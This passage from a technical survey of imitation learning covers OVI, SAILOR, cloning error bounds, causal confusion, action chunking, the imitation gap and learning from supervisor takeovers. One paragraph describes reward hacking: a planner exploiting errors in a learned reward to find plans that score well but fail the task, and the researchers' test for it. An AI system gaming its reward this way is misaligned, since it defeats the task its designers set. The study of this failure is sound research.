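3. Find the candidate under which this policy's choices cost the most compared with the expert's answers.
4. Make the actions that this candidate rates as costly less likely, and return to step 3.

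After a set number of repetitions, the average of these policies becomes the policy for that step. The states at each step depend only on earlier decisions, so they stay fixed while that step's policy changes.

Suppose a barrel stands in the road and the expert always passes it on the left. Every candidate assigns a penalty of 0 to passing on either side and 30 to driving straight into the barrel. The first policy chooses each of the three actions a third of the time, so its average penalty is 10. The updates make driving straight ahead rarer until the average penalty is close to 0, but they leave left and right equally likely. DAgger would keep training the learner to pass on the left.

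OVI can therefore match the expert's *return*, its expected total reward, without matching its state distribution. GAIL instead matches the state distribution in order to match the return. In a synthetic task with an enormous number of equally good policies, Viano and colleagues found that OVI approached the expert's return much faster than DAgger. The distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions shrank under DAgger but stayed constant under OVI.

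The main theorem states how many answers from the expert are enough. To come within g of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs about

T⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log A · log(F/δ) / g⁴

answers, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Q_max is the largest possible total reward, A is the number of actions and F is the number of candidate functions. The number of states doesn't appear, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy.

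The drawback is that the requirements grow steeply with the desired accuracy and the horizon. Halving g takes 16 times as many answers, or 4 times as many if the class is convex. A variant, OVI+, also needs only 4 times as many answers, but it still needs 16 times as much practice. Guarantees for cloning and DAgger depend less on the horizon if the learner can represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based methods can do equally well.

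### Why recordings are not enough for this

Passing the barrel on the right takes the learner to places where the expert never goes. It can find out what to do there by asking the expert, as in DAgger, but not from recordings alone.

Suppose two routes are equally good when the expert drives them, and the expert always takes the left one. The right route has a turn that no recording shows, and two candidate value functions disagree about which way to go there. They agree on everything in the recordings, so even unlimited recordings wouldn't show which one is correct. A learner that chooses at random between equally valued actions takes the right route half the time and guesses wrong at the turn half of those times, so it fails in a quarter of its drives.

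Viano and colleagues prove that this can happen in tasks with only two steps, three states and two candidates. Any method that derives its policy from the candidates' scores falls short of the expert by at least a quarter of a point in one of the tasks, no matter how many recordings it has.

A learner could get around the first theorem by copying the expert's preference for the left. A second theorem covers this possibility, using tasks with many starting states. Every method that uses only recordings, including cloning, needs recordings at least in proportion to the number of states, even with just two candidates. OVI can solve these tasks with one expert answer from outside the recorded states. Recordings can still be enough under other assumptions. Cloning can succeed if the learner can represent the expert's policy, and a value-based method can succeed if an optimal expert's recordings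 cover enough of the states.

### What the candidate functions have to contain

An expert's value function can be much simpler than its policy. Viano and colleagues construct tasks in which the expert chooses between two equally good actions using a complicated rule about the observation. If the observation is ten black or white pixels, a policy class that covers every possible rule must contain more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. The value function is the same for every rule, because both actions are worth the same, and a class with two adjustable numbers can represent it.

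Knowing the reward function would not adequately replace these candidates. In another set of two-step tasks, the learner knows the reward function exactly, can practice and can question the expert, but it still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. The reward function identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them, while the expert's value function contains both kinds of information.

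But if the expert is optimal, OVI's candidates can also be functions that give the highest score to every action the expert might take and zero to all others. A designer can build such functions from a list of possible expert policies, without estimating how much reward follows an action.

This shortcut can fail with a suboptimal expert. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 and the other 0, and the expert takes the better one 90% of the time. Because the expert might take either action, both get the highest score. A learner that relies on these scores chooses each action half the time and earns, on average, 0.4 less per step than the expert.

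### Small networks learning from a larger one

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. The experts were networks with two layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. They got either 10 recorded expert episodes or 10 rounds of expert answers on their own episodes. Each test used 50 random seeds.

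With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. It also beat SPOIL, a value-based method that learns only from recordings.

On the cart and the two-link arm, both value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, OVI and DAgger did best, which suggests that the expert's answers mattered more there than value functions did.

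Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the tested one used a single policy for the whole episode, approximated the updates with neural networks, and trained on expert episodes as well as the learner's own. The experiments support the general idea but don't test the theorem's guarantee. They also measure return from ordinary starting states, so they don't measure recovery from mistakes separately.

Viano and colleagues suggest using OVI to train language models that write out their reasoning. A value function would let the model choose one token at a time, whereas an earlier reward-based method has to search over complete responses. They haven't yet tested this on a language model.

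### Searching for a way back at run time

OVI still needs an expert to answer questions during training. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot controller that learns how to recover from mistakes using ordinary demonstrations and its own practice. When it acts, it predicts where different corrections would lead and picks one that should bring it back to states like the expert's.

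SAILOR has four learned parts:

- a *base policy*, trained by cloning, that proposes the next eight actions;
- a *world model* that predicts what those actions would lead to, in a compressed representation of the camera images and the robot's position;
- a *reward model* that scores how expert-like each predicted state is;
- a *critic* that estimates the total of these scores beyond the eight predicted steps.

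Suppose the gripper has just missed a can, and the base policy proposes continuing to the bin empty. SAILOR generates 256 random changes to the proposed actions and predicts the result of each. Plans that bring the gripper back to the can should lead to states that look more like the demonstrations. SAILOR then searches among changes similar to the best ones, repeating the process for a total of six rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state and searches again.

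The score of a plan is

r(z₀) + γr(z₁) + … + γ⁷r(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈),

where z₀ to z₈ are the predicted states, r is the reward model, V is the critic and γ is a discount of 0.997. The reward model trains like the discriminator in adversarial imitation and receives no information about whether the robot completed the task.

The robot first practices with the base policy alone for about 20% of the allowed interaction. It then practices with the full search while the other three parts continue training on a mixture of demonstrations and practice. Occasionally, the base policy also trains on the actions the search would choose in recently visited states. This is a DAgger update with the search in place of the expert.

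Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks from three robotics benchmarks. The tasks included opening a door, stacking blocks, fitting a tool into a slot and putting food into the right bins. They mainly compared SAILOR with a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. They trained this policy by cloning on the same demonstrations as SAILOR. The number of demonstrations ranged from 1–5 for the door up to 100 for the hardest tasks. Each measurement used 50 attempts and three training seeds.

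SAILOR had higher success rates than the diffusion policy on all 12 tasks at every number of demonstrations tested, and the gap was especially large when demonstrations were few. On three tasks, the researchers gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, five to ten times as many as before. Its performance leveled off after about 100 and remained below SAILOR's.

SAILOR also had between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice on each task, while the cloned policy had none. The comparison shows that practice can replace many additional demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from searching. A second baseline did practice, using reinforcement learning on a learned reward to update the diffusion policy directly. It couldn't match SAILOR even with five times as much interaction, which is better evidence that the world model and the search help.

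To test recovery more directly, the researchers let the base policy run until it failed, returned the simulation to a point where failure was not yet certain, and let SAILOR finish. In the examples they present, SAILOR completed the task from these points. The learned reward also separated the failures from the successes, including a case in which the robot grasped a tool properly but narrowly missed when hanging it up. These examples show that SAILOR can correct the base policy's mistakes, but they don't establish how often it does so.

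A search can also exploit errors in a learned reward by finding plans that score well but fail at the task, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Jain and colleagues checked for it by increasing the number of sampled plans. Success rates rose as the number increased to 256, the number used in training, and did not fall with eight times as many. This is reassuring for searches close to the base policy's plan, but the experiment didn't test searches further from that plan.

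### Where the estimates come from

The methods differ in what they estimate about the future and in who or what supplies the information:

| Method | Estimate of the future | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTe | Task cost if the expert takes over after one action | A task cost, measured while the expert finishes the episode |
| OVI | A score for each action | Candidate functions from the designer, compared using the expert's answers |
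| SAILOR | The next few states, and how expert-like they and later states will be | Demonstrations and the learner's own practice |

AggreVaTe's estimates can be checked against measured costs, but its finished policy may contain no explicit forecast, since a classifier can learn to avoid costly actions without predicting their cost. OVI never compares its candidates with observed rewards. Each update uses the candidate with the largest difference between learner and expert, which may not be the most accurate one. OVI's finished policy chooses actions from scores for the current state and doesn't predict the next state.

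SAILOR explicitly predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing, which bears directly on whether such learners pursue outcomes. Practice tests its predictions of states, but its standard for a good outcome comes from the demonstrations. The base policy also learns to copy the search's corrections, so it can learn to make some of the same recoveries without searching. Watching the robot steer its gripper back to the can would not show whether the search or the base policy had produced the movement.

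## Whether training on the learner's own states is necessary

Noise injection suggests that a learner can acquire recovery in situations it has not reached itself, because the expert does all the acting during training. People often conclude the opposite from DAgger, adversarial imitation and SAILOR, which all let the learner act during training. Training on the learner's own states may also be unnecessary if a clone has enough recordings to make its mistakes rare, since it would then hardly need to recover.

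### Counting bad drives instead of bad steps

Foster and colleagues analyze cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is also the usual training objective for language models. The policy gives each action a probability, and training minimizes the sum of log(1/probability) over the recorded actions. This finds the policy that makes the recordings as a whole most probable.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and its policy is one of the |Π| policies that the learner chooses among. With n recordings, the bound is

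extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the most that an episode can cost. If every step can cost up to 1, then R is T, and episodes twice as long require twice as many recordings. The older analysis required four times as many. If the whole episode can cost at most 1, for example because all that matters is whether the car arrives, the horizon disappears from the bound.

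The T²ε bound is still correct, but it uses ε, the error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues use p, the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a drive. Their cars follow the same path until the first disagreement, so p is the same whichever of them is driving. The extra cost is therefore at most Rp, and covariate shift does not increase this bound.

The learner that chose the wrong branch at a fork half the time and otherwise copied perfectly has an ε of 1% and a p of one half over 50 steps, so both bounds allow an extra cost of 25. But training on whole recordings would quickly rule this learner out, because it makes the expert's choice at the fork only half the time. Ten recordings therefore have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under its policy and 1 under the expert's.

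After n recordings, the policies that still fit have a p of roughly log|Π|/n. Their ε can be that large only if they are wrong at almost every step of their bad drives, and then the damage is about Tε. The older calculation multiplied this large ε by T², as if each bad drive contained a single error, but no learner can have both an ε that large and only one error per bad drive.

The new bound counts every drive in which the learner departs from the expert as the worst possible outcome, and it is low only because such drives are rare. It doesn't depend on recovery, so a clone can satisfy it and still be unable to steer back from the edge of the lane.

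It also requires the learner to use one policy, or at least shared parameters, for all steps, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, so the dependence on T becomes quadratic again and DAgger regains its advantage when the recoverability constant u is small. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can grow as T² even with shared parameters, but so can the number of episodes needed by a learner that queries the expert.

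### What interaction can and cannot add

Foster and colleagues prove that questioning the expert does not help in general. For any number of episodes n, they construct a task with two states, two actions and u equal to only 1, in which every method can still lose at least a constant times T/n.

Suppose one drive in a thousand takes place in fog from start to finish. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded drives include no fog, and a learner trained on such a set may get every step wrong when it drives in fog. DAgger has the same problem, because the learner's actions during its own 1,000 drives don't make fog more likely.

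Interaction can still help in particular tasks. In one of the paper's constructions, the expert's first decision follows a rule that is very hard to learn, but its second is simple. DAgger can get the first decision wrong and learn to correct it at the second. In another, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which policy the expert is using. A learner that goes there deliberately needs only a few episodes, but DAgger does no better than cloning because it doesn't look for informative states.

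They then tested the effect of the horizon by varying episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and the Atari game Beamrider. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner started from new random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the expert's total was about the same at every episode length.

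For a given number of recordings, the gap between learner and expert barely changed with the horizon on Walker2d and shrank on Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer recordings contain more examples. Because of the rescaling, a constant gap means the loss in original points grows in proportion to the horizon. Walker2d's actions are continuous, so errors could have grown exponentially, but they did not.

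In two further tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. It grew slightly on a grid where a car had to avoid obstacles, and clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the bracket result to the task, since longer sequences require a more complex expert, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise. None of the four experiments started the learner off course, so they don't test recovery.

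### When the recordings contain slips

The bound compares the learner with the expert as recorded, including any slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how a learner can match what the expert would have done without the slips. In their model, the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. Even if the learner is given η and the noise distribution, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon T, as (1 − η)^−T.

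If the expert slips at 5% of steps, about 8% of 50-step recordings contain no slips, but only about 1 in 28,500 of 200-step recordings do. A learner that avoids slips may therefore reach states that the recordings hardly cover. It leaves the recorded states because it performs better than the recordings, not because it has made a mistake. If the same imperfect expert labels the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most as T².

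Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token, much as DAgger's expert labels the learner's states. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time. The other was solving school mathematics problems, with a teacher that chose its tokens much more randomly than usual. Their version of distillation clearly beat both cloning and standard distillation when the teacher was noisy, and performed about as well as they did when the teacher was not.

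### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues) classifies imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will visit. It measures the second condition by C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Extra cost of cloning | What the learner needs |
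|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | Recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, so C is finite | At most CuTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε | An expert who answers questions |

The advice for the easy regime is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible model. In the hard regime, the learner will keep making mistakes and reach states where no recording shows what to do.

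For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It runs the learner in a simulator and gives more weight to recorded examples from states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. If the learner spends 10% of its time at the lane edge and the expert spends 2%, each recorded example from the edge counts five times. A network too small to copy the expert in every state then makes its errors where they do less harm.

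The correct weights depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the weights, so ALICE alternates between running the learner and retraining it, as DAgger does. It uses the learner's own runs but does not query the expert again. If it estimates the weights perfectly, its extra cost is at most uTε. With T = 50, ε = 0.01, u = 2 and C = 5, the bound on extra cost is 5 for cloning and 1 for ALICE, but ALICE's ε is the error rate on the reweighted examples, which may be harder to reduce.

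A variant compares the states that follow the learner's actions with those that followed the expert's. It doesn't require C to be finite, but it works only if the learner can return to the expert's states in a single step. If returning takes longer, the learner's error can again grow as T².

Later theory supports the division. Viano and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that when the learner can't represent the expert, no method limited to recordings can avoid a factor measuring coverage. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites ten empirical studies in which querying the expert somewhat reduced the growth of errors.

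### Benchmarks that plain cloning solves

Spencer and colleagues believe that many real problems belong to the middle regime, but they could not demonstrate ALICE on the standard benchmarks because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement. These are some of its scores with 25 full recordings, averaged over seven random seeds:

| Task | Expert | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
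| MountainCar | −100 | −108 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

The gap was larger on Ant, but scores on that task varied so much that it was still within the expert's normal range. Researchers had used several of these tasks to promote GAIL and its successors. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, and report that it reached reasonable scores when they used different networks and trained them more thoroughly.

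This makes a good score on these tasks weak evidence that a method prevents compounding error, but it doesn't refute GAIL's advantage with four thinned recordings, a much harder test for a clone. Spencer and colleagues want benchmarks in which the learner can't fully represent the expert but the recordings still cover enough states. They would measure performance by how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches.

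### The car that only brakes when it is already braking

Driving systems that receive their own previous action as input often learn to repeat it. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. Once the learner brakes by mistake, it receives braking as its previous action and keeps braking.

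de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a similar case in which the camera image includes a brake light on the dashboard. The learner brakes when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Covering the dashboard makes the learner drive better, even though it now has less information.

Suppose an expert driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps out of 1,000, and a light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of braking and the first step after it, so its error rate on the recording is 0.2%. When the learner drives by this rule, the light never comes on, so the car never brakes. If errors are counted per drive instead of per step, the rule is wrong on every recording that includes braking.

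To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained learners on MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games with the previous action added to the input. They trained other learners with noise in its place or, for the Atari games, with the unaltered images. Both groups had almost no error on held-out recordings. But in MountainCar, Hopper and Pong, the learners that saw the previous action needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others, or never did.

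They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. Giving the policy a history of the car's movements improved its predictions of the expert's actions, but the car hit things nearly twice as often (6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without the history) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*. In their account, the previous state and action are confounders because they influence both what the learner sees now and what the expert does now. They train one network that can ignore any combination of inputs, then find out which inputs it should ignore. The learner can do this by asking the expert about states where the network's action depends on which inputs it ignores, and this took far fewer questions than DAgger. It can also try each combination and compare the total rewards, but that requires a task reward.

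Spencer and colleagues reply that these experiments are not strictly confounded, because the learner can observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited recordings of every situation and a flexible enough model, cloning would learn the right rule. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited model, made worse because the learner's actions affect its later inputs. They agree that if a variable the learner couldn't observe influenced both the input and the expert's action, cloning would fail even with unlimited data.

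In their own experiments, including the previous action lowered the clone's score on Walker2d from 5,349 to 4,451 and made it vary much more between runs, but barely changed its score on MountainCar.

The disagreement matters in practice because it is about whether more data will help. The rule of braking when the brake light is on fails at the start of every braking episode, so a learner that can recognize pedestrians would learn to reject it with enough recordings. A learner that recognizes pedestrians poorly may find no better rule, even with more data.

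*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) agrees that these experiments contain no explicit hidden confounders, but adds that one can model the misleading correlation as if a hidden confounder caused it. The hazard that made the driver brake would then be the hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the problem as unsolved under either name. According to its review, each known case has needed either its own fix or the general but resource-intensive remedy of querying the expert, as in DAgger. The paper also describes a case in which part of a network can fit one term of its target exactly by copying its input. More data can't remove this shortcut, because it solves the imitation problem exactly.

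### A test on robots that act without looking

Action chunking is usually said to help robots because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose that it helps mainly because human demonstrators rely on memory, while most robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames.

Suppose a demonstrator pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. A policy whose input is only two frames has no way to determine how long it has been waiting, so it keeps predicting that it should wait. If it executes a long sequence of actions before predicting again, it gets through the pause.

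The test used a simulated furniture task in which a robot must screw a leg into a table top. The policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking new frames. One scripted expert used only information also available to the policy. A second had hidden plans, delays and repeated alignment movements.

Policies that copied the first expert, which was memoryless, did best when they made a new observation after every action. Policies that copied a person or the second expert did best when they carried out a sequence of actions of intermediate length between observations. Three other tasks showed the same difference between copying humans and copying memoryless experts.

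Zeng and colleagues then tested the compounding-error explanation with HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger. If compounding error were the main explanation, corrections to the learner's own failures should help most when the policy takes new observations often, and the best sequence length should shrink toward one action.

They began with policies trained on 200 demonstrations from each scripted expert and ran the procedure separately for sequences of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions. In each of three rounds, they collected 50 failures for each length. One person marked the first step of the deviation that led to each failure, the simulator returned to that step, and the scripted expert completed the task. Each round added 40 of these corrections to the training data. In total, that person annotated 1,500 failures.

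The best sequence length did not noticeably change for policies that copied the expert with memory, and it became only slightly shorter for the others. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and trouble with the screw. They did not stop robots from aligning the leg over and over, because they came from the same expert and the policy still had no information about how often it had already tried.

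Increasing the number of demonstrations gave similar results. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error mattered. Between 200 and 1,000, more data only slightly affected the best sequence length. Disturbing the expert with noise raised some success rates without clearly changing the best length, but Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a clean test, because the noise could bias the result in either direction. It may favor long sequences by making the expert's choices look more ambiguous, or short ones because the later actions in each recorded sequence correct for disturbances that the sequence leaves out.

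Longer memory had a much larger effect. Policies that saw 16 or 20 frames did best when they carried out only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with memory, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the success rate rose from 75% with two frames and eight actions to 90% with eight frames and two actions, but each figure comes from only 20 trials.

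The HG-DAgger test covered one task and three rounds, so it doesn't show that compounding error is generally unimportant. An earlier study found long sequences useful even with an expert that needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's small dataset may have made compounding error worse, or that keeping only the successful attempts of an expert that often failed may have introduced a hidden dependence on the past.

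### Which ingredient is missing

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends tracing imitation failures to data coverage, the length of the history or action sequence, training choices, or changes between training and use, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. For recovery, the right remedy depends on why the learner leaves the expert's states.

If a learner rarely makes mistakes, and more data makes them rarer, ordinary recordings of the expert may be enough for good average performance. But the learner won't have learned how to recover when a gust of wind pushes the car to the edge of the lane unless its training includes off-course states in some form. An engineer who can predict those states can supply them without letting the learner drive. Pomerleau did this by shifting camera images, and DART does it by adding noise to the expert's actions.

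The learner's own runs are most valuable when nobody can predict which states the learner will reach, for example because it misreads junctions or is too small to copy the expert everywhere. These runs show which states matter, but not what to do in them. If the recordings already cover those states, giving those parts of the recordings more weight may be enough. Otherwise, an expert has to supply the missing actions, or the learner has to practise recovering, using a learned reward.

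A learner doesn't always need to train on the states it reaches itself to learn to recover from mistakes. Those states are often the best guide to what the training data lack, but even expert corrections in them won't help if the right action depends on information missing from the learner's observations and memory.

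## Where copying an expert fails to teach recovery

An expert that already knows the goal's location never has to look for it, so its actions can't show a learner how to search. Engineers often choose such experts because, in simulation, a planning program with access to the full map can label as many states as they want for a robot that will later have only a camera.

### An expert that never has to search

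*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a corridor. The goal is at the left end in half of the episodes and at the right end in the rest. The learner starts in the middle and can see only a short distance, so it should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal. The learner can't tell the two kinds of episode apart from the middle, so the policy that best fits the teacher's actions goes left or right with equal probability at every step.

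If the corridor extends 20 steps each way and the learner sees one step ahead, this random walk takes an average of 19² = 361 steps to come within sight of an end, compared with 19 for walking straight there. DAgger doesn't help, because the teacher's labels for the learner's own walk are also split evenly between "left" and "right".

More generally, Weihs and colleagues prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the learner:

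π_learner(a|o) = E[π_teacher(a|s), given that the learner observes o].

They call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the *imitation gap*. In tests on a two-dimensional version of the corridor, learners did nearly as well as possible when their teacher saw only as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw slightly farther.

The average can also be harmful. In another of their tasks, the learner faces a row of, say, four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which is the same in every episode. The other three open without a code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2 each, and the order of these three changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows where the good door is and opens it immediately. A learner that copies the teacher picks one of the three at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67 on average. It would do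 better to work out the code for the first door, but the teacher never tries to open that one.

On this task, pure imitation methods, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning on the task reward scored 0, the score of an agent that avoids the free doors and never finds the code. ADVISOR, proposed by Weihs and colleagues, reached the best possible average of 1. It trains a second policy by imitation alone and measures the distance d between that policy's action probabilities and the teacher's. The main policy trains on the teacher's action with weight e^(−αd), where α is a constant, and on the task reward with the remaining weight. The reward therefore guides the main policy mostly where the teacher's choices can't be predicted from what the learner observes.

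A teacher with extra information can still be very useful. On a task that involved crossing a grid with rivers of lava, imitation scored 0.88 out of 1 and reward alone scored 0. Bagnell's lecture slides, *Learning by Cheating*, list walking robots, drones and self-driving cars that learned from such teachers. He explains that copying these teachers approximates a policy that acts as though everything hidden will become visible after the next step. Such a policy doesn't act to gather information, so it can do well if the information arrives anyway but fails when the learner has to explore deliberately.

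### A learner that treats its own guesses as evidence

Even when a learner does receive the information, it may not use it. Bagnell gives the example of a slot machine with five arms, numbered 0 to 4, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and always chooses it. The learner sees only its own past choices and whether each was correct. After training on recordings of the expert, it chose arm 1 a hundred times in a row, although every attempt failed. The expert in the recordings always repeated its previous choice, so the learner had learned to do the same. A learner trained with DAgger tried arms 1, 0, 2 and 3, and then stayed with arm 4, which was correct.

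Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of mistake *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so a model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

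They also worked out a slot-machine example in which nothing is certain. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the other four pays out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner picks arm 3 and wins nothing. This should count against arm 3, because a loss is only a third as likely on the best arm as on another. But the expert would be six times as likely to pick arm 3 if it were the best. A learner that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it multiplies the two factors (6 × 1/3 = 2), so every loss on arm 3 doubles the odds it assigns to arm 3 being the best.

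In one run, such a learner picked arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only 5 times and arm 1 was the best. Two of its three runs settled on a wrong arm. When Ortega and colleagues left out the factor of six, so that the learner learned from the results of its choices but not from the choices themselves, it was mostly choosing arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

DAgger's labels have the same effect. The learner trains to predict the expert's answer from its own past choices and their results. It made those choices without knowing the best arm, so only the wins and losses are evidence of the answer, and the learner comes to rely on them.

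Recordings can't replace these labels. If the learner picks a different arm from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the learner's arm may come from a machine with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues point out that neither more data nor a more flexible model removes the error. Foster and colleagues' result that cloning works with enough recordings doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which is impossible without the hidden information.

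The error matters less when the learner's observations reveal the hidden information clearly. In Bagnell's example, cloning an expert that chose a wrong arm 1% of the time worked better than cloning a perfect one. The imperfect expert's recordings included some failures followed by a switch to the correct arm, and the cloned learner switched after its first failure. But when 5% of the feedback was wrong, the learner got stuck again, presumably because the expert's previous choice was now a better guide than the feedback. Even with that feedback, the learner mostly chose the correct arm if the expert erred 20% of the time.

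Removing self-delusion doesn't close the imitation gap. According to Ortega and colleagues, the corrected learner in effect guesses the hidden fact, choosing each possibility in proportion to its probability, and does what the expert would do if the guess were true. The learner finds the slot machine's best arm this way after a few losses, but with the four doors it still opens one of the three free doors at random.

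### Copying a more skilled expert

A learner less skilled than its expert may copy the start of a plan it can't complete, as in AggreVaTe's example of a short road between two cliffs.

Matching the expert's overall behavior has a similar problem. In the essay *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

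The person never stacks the blocks slowly and fails in 5% of attempts. If the robot stacks them slowly, an observer can always tell the two apart, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behavior from the person's is infinite. If the robot fails every time, it matches the person in 5% of attempts, and the divergence is log(1/0.05) ≈ 3. By these measures, the best imitation is to fail every time, but the user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

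The example treats each attempt as a single choice. GAIL's discriminator scores one state and action at a time, so a slow robot that moves through the same positions as the expert might still score as partly expert-like. But the learned reward has no term for whether the blocks end up stacked, so the robot isn't guaranteed to make the right compromise.

Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximization. The robot could maximize a score for outcomes, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. But he would like to avoid some of the problems of maximization, so he thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

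### Learning from the moment a supervisor steps in

Sometimes the expert lacks skill. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Human-gated DAgger would teach the car to slam on the brakes too, but it would be better to avoid getting so close.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) learns from when a supervisor takes over. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the total reward, which means acting so that the supervisor doesn't need to take over. The supervisor's actions can be poor as long as takeovers tend to come when the learner is doing something wrong. Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

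They compared RLIF with DAgger using simulated supervisors. Each supervisor had a policy for acting, which could be very bad, and a separate value function for judging the learner. It took over with a probability of 95% if the value function rated its own action as better than the learner's by more than a set margin, and 5% otherwise. Some of the scores, on a scale where a reference expert gets 100:

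| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | Human-gated DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With a supervisor that could barely walk, RLIF still learned to walk as well as the reference expert. But when the supervisor took over at random times, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 19, so the useful information was in the timing. That timing came from a value function, which estimates future task reward, so the takeovers gave the learner information about a reward it never received. In the DAgger runs, takeovers instead depended on how far the learner's action was from the supervisor's, or came at random. Better timing might have helped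 DAgger somewhat, but it would still have copied a bad walker's actions.

The theory also depends on this separate judgment. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, DAgger's performance guarantee is limited by how far the supervisor's actions fall short of the best possible policy. RLIF's guarantee depends on the smaller of two shortfalls, the one in the supervisor's actions and the one in the policy behind its judgments. Both guarantees include the same kind of error term and assume that the supervisor's own behavior wouldn't trigger a takeover.

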